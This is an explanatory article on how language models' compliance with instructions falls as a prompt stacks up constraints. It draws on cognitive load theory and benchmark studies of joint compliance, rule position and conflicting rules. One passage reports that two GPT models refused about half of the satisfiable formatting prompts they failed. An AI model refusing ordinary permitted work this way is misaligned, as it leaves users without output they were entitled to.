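# What happens when one prompt asks a language model to check facts, style and logic together

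## What the model is asked to do, and how overload is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing and then tune it to follow instructions, so that it can answer a user's typed request (a prompt). One prompt often contains several demands. A user may want the model to check a draft for errors, test its reasoning, shorten it and change its tone in a single reply. Since about 2023, researchers have measured how such demands affect one another. Some describe the resulting losses in performance as "cognitive overload", a term from the psychology of learning.

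### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 150-word answer takes roughly 200 rounds. Many current models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before the visible answer, and they produce that reasoning token by token too.

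The context window is the largest amount of text, prompt and answer together, that a model can take into account at once. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) puts it at tens of thousands or even millions of words, so a few instructions and a short draft take up a tiny part of it. Some text within the window counts for more than other text. As *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes it, the model scores every earlier position relative to the current one, turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. "Attention" here means this calculation, which the model carries out many times for each token.

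A human editor can read a draft once for facts and again for style, then count the words at the end. A model that answers directly writes its answer in one pass, token by token, and has to meet every demand in the prompt as it writes. Thinking mode lets it write a draft first, but the visible answer still has to meet all the demands together.

### The Panama Canal draft

Suppose a user has a 600-word draft on the Panama Canal that contains one false date and one faulty causal inference. The draft gives the canal's opening year as 1904 instead of 1914. The writer also concludes that the canal caused San Francisco's growth because the city grew after the opening, although it had already been growing for decades. The user asks the model to correct the facts, repair the logic and rewrite the draft in a friendly style in exactly 150 words, without the words "canal" and "however".

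Some of these demands are tasks, which are the work itself, and the rest are constraints, which are rules about the answer's form or content.

| Demand | Kind | What a grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the facts | Task | 1914 in place of 1904 |
| Repair the logic | Task | No unsupported claim that the canal caused the growth |
| Friendly style | Constraint | A judgement of tone |
| Exactly 150 words | Constraint | A word count |
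| No "canal" | Constraint | A text search |
| No "however" | Constraint | A text search |

The two kinds are harder to separate in the writing than in the table. Cutting 600 words to 150 removes three quarters of the draft, which requires choosing which facts to drop. Repairing the inference adds words, because a careful causal claim is usually longer than a careless one. After "the Panama", the most likely next word is one the user has ruled out.

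### Compliance and task accuracy

Studies of crowded prompts measure compliance, which is whether the answer obeys a constraint, and task accuracy, which is whether its substance is right. An answer can pass one and fail the other. A cheerful text of exactly 150 words that avoids both forbidden words complies perfectly, but it fails the factual task if it gives 1904 as the year the first ships passed through. A text that gives the correct year, 1914, and drops the bad inference is accurate, but it fails on compliance if it runs to 163 words and contains "however".

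The model may also leave out the opening year, which is an easy way to save words. That answer passes if the grader searches for false statements but fails if the grader searches for "1914", so reported accuracy depends on grading choices like this one.

Compliance is often easier to score. According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), Zhou and colleagues built the IFEval test set in 2023 from rules that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a required word. They wanted to avoid the cost of human graders and the bias of a second model acting as judge. In the Panama prompt, a program can check every constraint except the friendly style.

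*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined 15 types of IFEval rule with questions from other test sets. A program scored rule-following and answer correctness separately. For arithmetic, it compared the last number in the response with the right answer. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can mark a correct solution wrong if another number follows the answer.

### The same item with and without the added demand

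The basic design is to give the model the same item twice, once alone and once with the added demand, and take the difference between the scores. Both scores are necessary because a model that misses the date on a crowded prompt might have missed it even with nothing else to do. If a model corrected the year in 95 of 100 answers when that was its only task, and in 80 of 100 with the full Panama prompt, the interference would be 15 percentage points.

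Mittal measured compliance this way in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The starting prompts already paired a constraint with a small writing task, and the three models followed 86–89% of the constraints. Compliance fell to 79–84% when Mittal appended one problem from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and to 67–72% with five problems.

Mittal also measures how a constraint affects the task. Adding a formatting rule to single arithmetic problems lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 86%. The paper's best-known figure is a larger drop, from 93% to 27%, which Mittal attributes to the rule. But this compares single problems without a rule to sets of three problems with one, so it mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of two more problems. With five problems and a rule, the model scored 54%, twice its score with three, which is hard to explain by load alone.

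Adding a second task to a prompt also adds text, which may lower accuracy by itself even when the test items are identical. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) separates the two effects. Models answered yes-or-no questions about sentences, some of them absurd, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. They saw each sentence alone, then with sums scattered among its words and an instruction to ignore them, then with the same sums and an instruction to solve them. In four of six sentence types, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread the absurd sentences more often when they had to solve the sums than when they had to ignore them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally lost about as much accuracy when ignoring the sums as when solving them, so the extra text is enough to explain their loss.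 A study without the ignore condition would have attributed that loss to the second task.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) used similar controls on newer systems. Models counted identical items in a row, and Dai and Fan recorded their counting capacity, the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. Before the row, they placed either a second task or a control text of matched length. The controls left the capacity of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 0.90 to 1.03 of its usual value. Following a chain of pointers from item to item lowered it to 0.67 in Claude Sonnet 5. Applying a recolouring rule to a grid lowered it to 0.81 in Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Dai and Fan could not distinguish that from the matched control at 0.91. Applying a rule to a row appeared to lower the two models' capacity by 36% and 28% in single runs,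 but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan ran each condition five times. Interference therefore depends on both the combination of tasks and the model, and noise in a single run can look like interference.

### Where "cognitive overload" comes from

Psychologists were measuring limits on how much a mind can handle at once long before language models existed. They use the term working memory for the ability to keep a few pieces of information in mind and use them. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people could hold about seven digits in immediate memory, and described how they stretch the limit by grouping items into chunks. Miller did not trust the number, and suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) gives a lower limit for the central store, three to five meaningful items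 in young adults.

The educational psychologist John Sweller built a theory of teaching on such limits. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), he argued that solving a problem by working back from the goal takes up a large amount of processing capacity. This leaves less for acquiring schemas, the organised knowledge that separates experts from novices, so a pupil can finish the exercise and learn little from it.

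Cognitive load theory grew out of this argument. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (Sweller, 1994) treats it as constant for a given area. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, so a teacher can reduce it. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) gives the examples of a long calculation, which has a high intrinsic load, and an easy sum in the middle of irrelevant text, which has a high extraneous load. Later versions of the theory add germane load, the useful effort that goes into learning. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) summarizes the theory as holding that the three loads add up and that their sum should not exceed working memory.

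Psychologists dispute parts of cognitive load theory even as it applies to people. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) cites critics who doubt that the types of load simply add together, who find no reliable scale for telling them apart, and who complain that the theory can be made to fit any result after the fact.

### Carrying the theory over to language models

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, compare human working memory to a model's "attention budget", meaning how much it can hold and process at once. They warn against equating working memory with the context window. Listing 100 countries and their capitals produces a long answer but creates little load, because each entry is independent, while a short problem whose conditions all depend on one another creates a heavy load. By that standard, the Panama prompt creates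 a heavy load for its length, because each correction changes the word count and each cut may remove a correction.

Dai and Fan's measurements support the distinction. Across 205 models, median counting capacity rose only 1.6-fold over the release years, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. In half of their measurements, the counting limit was 50 items or fewer.

Shang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of load inside one small model, Mistral-7B. They measured attention entropy, which is higher when the attention weights are spread more evenly over the text. With inputs of matched length, it rose from 4.44 on the simplest arithmetic to 6.10 on the hardest. They also measured the perplexity of the correct answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. On hard questions, a little guidance lowered perplexity from 120.5 to 85.4, and long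 guidance raised it again. On easy questions, it rose from 3.37 to 3.45 as instructions grew longer, which they interpret as extraneous load.

This is weak evidence. A rise of 0.08 is very small, and a harder sum may have more parts that matter, so spreading attention more widely could be the right way to solve it rather than a sign of strain. Shang and colleagues offer the two measures as evidence for an analogy, not as proof of a mechanism.

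Adapala's version is more formal and defines load differently. Intrinsic load is the number of relevant tokens in the prompt, extraneous load is the number of irrelevant ones, and overload begins when

L(intrinsic) + L(extraneous) > W,

where W is the model's working-memory capacity. Length, which Shang and colleagues set aside as a misunderstanding, is here the whole of the load. Adapala tested the idea on 200 questions that require several linked facts, and mixed in irrelevant passages until they made up 20, 50 or 80% of the text. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% correctly with no added text, then 82%, 78% and 72%. With neutral filler in place of the irrelevant passages it scored 82%, so length alone probably does not explain the decline.

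The other four models provide little evidence about the effect of load. Three scored 0% even on the clean questions, so load could not lower their scores, and GPT-4o often stopped before giving its final answer. Adapala therefore limits the conclusion to Gemini. Even Gemini's result fits the formula poorly, because the formula implies a sharp drop once the total passes W, but the measured decline was gradual.

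Neither scheme was designed for constraints such as the 150-word limit. In the theory and in both papers, extraneous load is material that does not help, but the user wants this limit. It could count as extraneous to correcting the date or as part of the difficulty of the job, and the theory does not settle which.

The analogy is about behaviour, in that people and models both get worse as demands pile up, sometimes in the same pattern. Emura and Sugawara also ran their sentence test on people. Accuracy on the absurd sentences fell from 92% when they were shown alone to 84% with sums to ignore and 75% with sums to solve, though only 14 participants remained after screening, too few for a statistical test. Gong gave 15 models the N-back task, which involves reporting whether each letter in a stream matches the letter N places earlier. The models did worse as N grew and made the typical human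 mistake of reporting a match when the same letter had appeared one place too near or too far. At N = 2, they did this for 79% of such letters, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

People and models can make similar errors for different reasons. Forgetting is an obvious cause in people, who lose earlier words as they read on. Oh and Linzen point out that a model keeps its record of those words without decay, and can repeat one from many pages back. So a model that leaves 1904 in the Panama text still has the user's full instruction.

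Gong tested the cause directly and found that the models usually located the right letter, but the content of other recent letters interfered when they used it to make a decision. Gong considers this consistent with theories that explain human memory limits by competition between items. This is some evidence that, on one letter task, models of up to 14 billion parameters resemble people in the cause of their limits as well as in their scores. We don't know whether the same is true of a much larger model editing a draft.

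People under heavy load often feel strain, and psychologists can ask them about it. Compliance rates, accuracy and attention weights show only what a model writes and computes, and any of them could fall without the model experiencing anything.

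## How compliance falls as constraints accumulate

A user who needs an answer to obey all four constraints in the Panama prompt may have little use for one that obeys three. Researchers therefore report both the per-constraint rate, which is the average share of constraints a model obeys, and joint compliance, which is the share of its answers that obey every constraint. An answer that obeys three of four constraints scores 75% on the first measure and zero on the second.

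### The product rule

Suppose a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, independently of the others. It then meets all of them with probability p^k. If p is 95%, the model meets all of its constraints 77% of the time when there are five and 60% of the time when there are ten. To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the constraints don't interfere with each other. A model that handles each of ten constraints as well as it handles one will still fail 40% of the ten-constraint prompts. A fall in joint compliance is therefore evidence of overload only if p, the compliance rate for each constraint, also falls.

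Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built a test set called ManyIFEval from 216 writing tasks in IFEval. They attached between one and ten constraints to each task, such as a number of bullet points, a required keyword or a ban on commas. They kept the writing task the same as they added constraints, and they left out contradictory combinations.

GPT-4o obeyed 94% of constraints given alone and 85% of those given in groups of ten. Its joint compliance (obeying every constraint at once) fell from 94% for one constraint to 21% for ten. If each constraint had kept its 94% rate, the product rule would give 0.94^10, or 54%. With the 85% rate it gives 20%, almost exactly the observed figure. Having more constraints to satisfy therefore accounts for the fall from 94% to about 54%, and the rest comes from the model obeying each constraint less reliably when it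 is given with others. Across six models, predictions of joint compliance at ten constraints were off by an average of 34 percentage points when based on the rates for single constraints, and by two points when based on the rates within groups of ten.

Compliance with a rule can fall as others are added even if the model is not overloaded. Harada and colleagues also tested programming tasks with up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept their lines within 79 characters 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% and 2% of the time when there were five others. The programs still passed their functional tests about as often as before. Kutomanov uses this case to argue more generally that each new rule shrinks the set of acceptable answers, because all the rules apply to one text, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the decline comes from a limit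 of the model and how much from a harder task.

Reasoning before answering improved compliance. With ten constraints, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 53% joint compliance at low effort and 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, reached 38%, twice the score of DeepSeek-V3.

Programs graded these answers, and the scores depend heavily on the grader. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers instead, measured joint compliance rose from 57% to 82% with five constraints and from 21% to 66% with ten. GPT-4o missed more violations when there were more to find, which hid most of the decline.

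### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested 15 newer models on harder constraints. The benchmark has 36 types of constraint, all of which a program can check. They include an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter, sentences in alphabetical order, embedded whole numbers that add up to a given total, and small logic puzzles. Each prompt contained a topic and between one and twelve constraints in random order. A program rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy. With twelve constraints, it rejected about 98% of random draws. The results below are based on 314,108 checks of constraints in satisfiable prompts.

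A simple formula fits the average per-constraint rate:

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Vasileva fitted a formula to results from prompts with one to eight constraints. In this formula, a model meets a single constraint 72% of the time, and each added constraint multiplies the compliance rate per constraint by 0.922. With eight constraints, the formula gives 40.8%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. It also predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Joint compliance, which requires meeting every constraint in the prompt, fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

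For each model, Vasileva also reports the smallest number of constraints at which joint compliance drops below 50%.

| Constraints at which joint compliance first falls below 50% | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 235B, Grok 4.1 |
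| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Vasileva summarizes this as a breakdown beyond five or six constraints and notes that this range is close to Miller's and Cowan's limits for human memory, without claiming a shared mechanism. The table gives little support to the comparison, because only two of the 15 models reach that range and the numbers would change with a different cut-off or easier constraints.

Models also differ widely from the average curve. GPT-5.5 met 98% of constraints at k = 1 and 80% at k = 8, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 81% to 12%. Part of DeepSeek's fall was due to the token limit rather than a failure to follow instructions. Most models had 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and some ran out. In a control run with a different token allowance, DeepSeek's threshold rose from three constraints to five. Claude 4.7 Opus, which Vasileva ran with 16,384 tokens, would have ranked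 tenth instead of second with the standard allowance.

Programs make grading errors too, but unlike a lenient judge, they mostly fail answers that should pass. An audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types found that about 10% of recorded failures were doubtful. In one common case, an essay avoided the letter "j" but failed because a note at the end mentioned the letter. Vasileva fixed most of these problems before the final analysis. Programs also pass some answers that meet a rule only technically. In 82% of the answers that passed the rule requiring code blocks, the blocks were empty.

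### Why the average rate predicts too little success

The product rule greatly underestimates joint compliance when applied to Vasileva's averages. At k = 8, the average per-constraint rate is 40.7%, so the rule gives a joint rate of about 0.08% (0.407^8). The observed rate was 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Most obviously, the average mixes strong and weak models. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none, their average is 40%. But the first still satisfies all eight constraints 17% of the time, so the pair averages over 8%. Applying the product rule to each of the 15 models using its own rate at k = 8, then averaging, gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

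Much of the remaining gap probably comes from answers that fail as a whole. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the tags that marked its final answer, so the program graded its reasoning text instead. Such failures lower the per-constraint rate without affecting the other answers. Over all prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of constraints and fully satisfied 39.4% of prompts, whereas Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of constraints but fully satisfied only 12.4% of prompts.

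Mixing easy and hard constraints can also raise joint compliance, but only if easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. If a program drew each constraint independently, the prompts with mostly easy constraints and those with mostly hard ones would cancel out exactly. Vasileva's compatibility check means the draws are not fully independent, which may explain some of the gap.

Apart from whole-answer failures, failures on different constraints were only weakly related. For 601 pairs of constraints, Vasileva calculated the coefficient φ, which is 1 if a model always fails two constraints together, 0 if the failures are unrelated and negative if failing one goes with meeting the other. The mean was 0.067, and more than half of the pairs lay between −0.05 and 0.05. The high values come from pairs that a single mistake can break, such as an exact sentence count and an acrostic spelled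 by the first letters of the sentences (φ = 0.50). An answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

Only one pair of constraints had a φ below −0.05, so almost no constraints in this set help each other, and users cannot avoid the decline in compliance by choosing a convenient combination. Particular constraints could still clash despite the low average, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that contradict each other outright.

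### Which constraints fail first

As constraints accumulated, compliance fell about twice as fast for constraints on text structure and sentence order as for constraints on words and letters. Models met an exact sentence count almost every time when it was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across all prompts that contained it. Compliance with a set number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences, fell from about 100% to 40%. The drops were smaller for a forbidden word, from 98% to 90%, and for a ban on digits, from 99% to 83%.

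Vasileva attributes the difference to how much a model must keep track of to meet each constraint. Each answer received both a pass or fail and a score for partial success, so an answer with 48 words instead of 50 scored 0.96 but still failed. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 79% and the pass rate 28%. The models evidently understood the rule but broke it at some point in the answer. As more constraints were added, compliance generally fell faster for those with a large gap between the two figures (correlation −0.58 between the gap and the slope of the decline). Compliance fell little for constraints that a model can satisfy once, such as using a required word.

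The forbidden-letter constraint does not fit this account. It requires attention at every word and has one of the largest gaps, yet models met it 47% of the time when it was the only constraint and 51% of the time overall. When they broke it, they usually did so in the first fifth of the answer. Vasileva interprets these as early slips that extra constraints do not make more likely.

In the Panama prompt, then, a model is most likely to avoid the two forbidden words and most likely to miss the exact length. The benchmark doesn't cover the friendly style or the two tasks. Vasileva rejected tone and factual accuracy as constraint types because no program can check them reliably.

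### Planning, correcting and trying again

If joint compliance depends mainly on the reliability of each constraint, a better organized prompt should change little. Vasileva tested this by telling Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing, and compared the results with a control run that had the same number of tokens. Planning barely slowed the decline. Each added constraint multiplied the per-constraint rate by 0.952 with a plan and 0.948 without one. Claude and GPT-5.5 planned every time they were told to, so the result isn't due to those two models ignoring the instruction.

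Asking the same three models to check and revise their own answers raised joint compliance by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, the least reliable of the three, by 3.7 points for another, and not at all for the third. One would expect this if a second pass mainly fixes answers that were nearly right.

Vasileva also let GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick answer each prompt five times, and counted a success if any answer met every constraint. If the attempts were independent, a model with success rate p per attempt would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5, so a 20% success rate would rise to 67%. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, where independent attempts would have gained 51 to 54. The five answers differed, but the models tended to fail the same prompts again. Five attempts raised Claude 4.6 Opus's threshold from three constraints to five, but users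 benefit only if they can pick out the successful answer.

### Dozens of rules, then hundreds

System prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's request, can contain far more than twelve rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, out of 160 essays for each model at each number of rules.

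| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, Gemini produced three perfect answers and Qwen 27B produced one, though Eliav describes the rate as zero by that point. No model produced a perfect answer from 120 rules onward.

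If Claude Sonnet 5's failures were independent, then by the product rule its 93.8% success rate with ten rules would imply a reliability of 99.4% per rule. Its 75% with 20 rules would imply 98.6%, and its 23.8% with 40 would imply 96.5%. At that last rate, about nine of the 160 answers with 80 rules should have been perfect, but none was. So reliability per rule fell here too, even though most of the added rules were simple ones about single words, and the harder rules about length and paragraphs made up a shrinking share of the list.

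Eliav also varied the format and placement of the rules, but neither change prevented the collapse in compliance. No format was consistently best among bulleted lists, plain lines, continuous prose and tables, although Gemini did markedly worse with prose and tables once there were 40 rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

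In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called IFScale to test 20 models. They asked each model to write a business report that included a list of 10 to 500 required words, and measured the share of those words that appeared. With 500 required words, the best model included 68%. Compliance declined in three patterns as the list grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and steeply, and models with this pattern levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

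When the list of required words was long, the models' errors were mostly omissions. With shorter lists, they were more likely to use a related word, such as "strategic" for "strategy". The reports usually stayed coherent, but those by o3 and o4-mini deteriorated. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. o4-mini's thinking time rose from 12 seconds with 10 words to over seven minutes with 250.

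### A rule that always means the same thing

The rules discussed so far all apply to the same meaningful text, and some are harder than others. Kutomanov tried to remove both complications by asking GPT-4o mini to copy a meaningless stream of common nouns while making a list of replacements, such as "lake" to "stone". Every rule was equally simple, each affected only its own word, and there was one correct answer. From 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules at once while getting 95% of replacements right.

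The number applies only to texts in which most words stay unchanged. It fell to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them when it had 64, even though that text was longer. So the number of rules alone does not determine how hard the task is, even when the rules are uniform.

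The length of the list had a separate, smaller effect. Each doubling cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third, which would lower a rate of 95% to roughly 92.5%. In a third of the requests, the model skipped, merged or dropped lines. Long texts and frequent replacements caused these errors, and the number of rules had no effect on their frequency when text length and the share of replaced words were held constant. If a long edited draft has missing or merged lines, the number of instructions may therefore not be the cause.

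### The place of a rule in the list

The order in which the user lists constraints seems to matter little when there are few of them. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found that position explained less than half a percent of the variation in success for any number of constraints up to 12, with no consistent advantage for the first or the last.

Models follow the early rules in a long list more reliably than the later ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the ratio of the error rate in the last third of a list to that in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists and peaked at around 150 to 200 required words. Beyond 300, when models were dropping words from all parts of the list, it settled between 1 and 1.5 for most models. In Kutomanov's experiment, compliance was about equal across the first eight rules. The odds of a correct replacement for rules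 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first rule, even though the later rules were closest to the text.

However, Kutomanov cites work by Li and colleagues on prompts with 3 to 20 required words, where GPT-4 favoured the early words and Llama 3 8B the late ones. Vasileva cites Zeng and colleagues, who found that order could change performance by up to 25% and that models did best with the hardest constraints first. Putting the most important rule first is an easy precaution in a long list, but it probably won't help much with only four constraints.

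### Why the limits differ so widely

Read as answers to one question, these results make no sense. The limit appears to be seven constraints, or 38, or more than 150.

| Study | Kind of rule | What counts as success | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | Mixed rules on form, many of them exact | Every rule obeyed | GPT-5.5 | Below 50% at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | Mixed rules on form, mostly easy | Every rule obeyed | o3-mini (high) | 78% at 10 |
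| Eliav | Mostly required and forbidden words | Every rule obeyed | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24% at 40, 0% at 80 |
| Kutomanov | Word replacements | Average share correct | GPT-4o mini | 95% at 37–38 |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Required words | Average share correct | Best of 20 models | 68% at 500 |

Reported compliance depends most on whether constraints are scored separately or an answer must meet all of them to pass. On ManyIFEval with ten constraints, GPT-4o meets 85% of the individual constraints, but only 21% of the same answers meet all ten. If GPT-4o mini applied each of Kutomanov's 38 rules once, with a 95% chance of success on each and independent errors, only 14% of its texts would be perfect. The "nearly perfect" reports with 150 keywords are also compatible with Eliav's scores of zero, since a model that includes each keyword 99% of the time would include all 150 in only about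 one report out of five.

Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. Models met a lone constraint from Vasileva's set only 72% of the time on average, because the set includes difficult ones such as writing a text with an exact number of characters. Harada and colleagues had removed the rules that models nearly always fail, and most of their models met a lone constraint more than 90% of the time. A small difference in these rates becomes a large one when they are multiplied across ten constraints.

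Compliance also depends on the model, and findings about this factor date fastest. With ten constraints on ManyIFEval, joint compliance ranged from zero for Gemma 2 2B to 78% for o3-mini. Within the GPT series, Vasileva's threshold rose from two constraints for GPT-5.2 to three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. The newest systems in these five studies are GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Stronger ones have appeared since, and their thresholds are probably higher. The product rule will apply to them too, so a model that meets each constraint 99% of the time will break at least one of ten constraints in about 10% of its answers.

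## When instructions conflict

Harada et al. and Vasileva removed contradictory sets of rules before testing any model. People who write their own prompts rarely check for contradictions, so some of their requests are impossible to meet in full. Models also fail some requests that are possible to meet.

### Kinds of conflict

Some rules, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150, contradict each other whatever the subject. Other contradictions depend on the numbers. A user can ask for three sentences whose first letters spell a word only if the word has three letters. Vasileva needed 14 checks for clashes of this sort, including one for prompts whose minimum sentence lengths add up to more words than the prompt allows.

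Instructions can also conflict because of the content. A model can describe a waterway in Panama without the word "canal", but if the draft mentions the Isthmian Canal Commission, the model cannot both name it correctly and obey a ban on the word. The same problem arises with a rule to cite only journal articles when no article contains the fact. The rules themselves are compatible, so comparing them won't reveal the conflict.

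Sometimes a model fails to follow two instructions together even though an answer could satisfy both. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for exactly five bullet points and for a section headed "Assumptions" with at least two items. The model followed each instruction every time when it was given alone, but never followed both together. It could have used two of the five bullets for the assumptions. Most likely it wrote five bullets of advice and then added the assumptions as extra bullets.

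### Compliance when nobody removes the contradictions

Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 instructions on format, length, vocabulary, structure, reasoning and content. They set aside two that needed a model to judge them, leaving 22 that a program can check. They then attached between 1 and 20 of these, chosen at random, to requests for advice. They left in impossible combinations, arguing that real prompts contain them too. The table gives the per-constraint rate.

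| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

GPT-5-mini was slightly better than the other two models with five instructions and by far the worst with 16. With 20 instructions, it again fell to about 20% on arithmetic problems but reached 44% on programming problems, level with Sonnet and ahead of Gemini.

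These failure rates include both instructions the model could have followed but didn't and instructions that were impossible to follow together. The paper lists 15 pairs of instructions that conflict in this way, and any set of 20 instructions contains enough of them to guarantee at least two failures. The number of failures then depends on which instructions the model follows. Nine of the 15 pairs involve JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Based on this list, when JSON is among the 20 instructions, an answer in JSON can satisfy about 11 of them on average, while an answer that ignores the JSON instruction can satisfy about 16. GPT-5-mini satisfied about four, so the impossible pairs explain only part of its decline.

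### Measuring conflict between two instructions

For each pair of instructions, Anand and Chattaraj calculated

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B).

P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which the model obeys each instruction on its own, and P(A and B) is the rate at which it obeys both when they appear together. The product rule predicts a rate of P(A)P(B) for the pair, so the instructions conflict if P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) is negative. With the five bullets and the "Assumptions" section, the model always obeys each instruction on its own but never obeys both together, which gives 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, the lowest possible value.

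The 22 instructions form 231 pairs. Leaving out the 15 impossible ones, Sonnet showed a statistically significant conflict in 26 of the remaining 216, or 12%. Some of the strongest were these:

| Pair | Each alone | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets; "Assumptions" section | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Valid JSON; first line of at most ten words | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
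| "Summary:" line at the end; "Confidence:" line | 100%, 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Exactly three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |
| At most 50 words; "Reasoning" heading | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |

The 12% is a rough figure. It lies just outside the paper's 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, and Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that the count depends on the significance test. Allowing for rounding in the products, the rates in the table are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 answers per pair, enough to establish a fall from 100% to zero but not a small difference.

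Instructions can also help each other. Sonnet had 42 pairs with a significant positive interaction, about as many as it had conflicts of both sorts. The instruction to name sources benefited most often, which the paper attributes to a required section giving the model a place to put the sources.

The three models agree only loosely on which pairs conflict. The rank correlations between their interaction scores range from 0.23 to 0.28, and they include the impossible pairs, which nearly every model fails. JSON caused the most conflicts in all three models, so that finding is more reliable than those about which other instructions conflict. GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts and the steepest decline. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that pairwise conflicts cause the collapse, and its appendix attributes that model's decline to accumulation instead.

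### One demand for JSON and four broken rules

In one test, GPT-5-mini had to follow eight instructions: mention a year, answer in valid JSON, use at most 50 words, include "therefore", finish with a "Summary:" line, give a title of at most ten words, add an "Assumptions" heading and write entirely in lowercase. The model returned 29 words of JSON that followed the first four instructions and broke the other four, with no error to alert the user.

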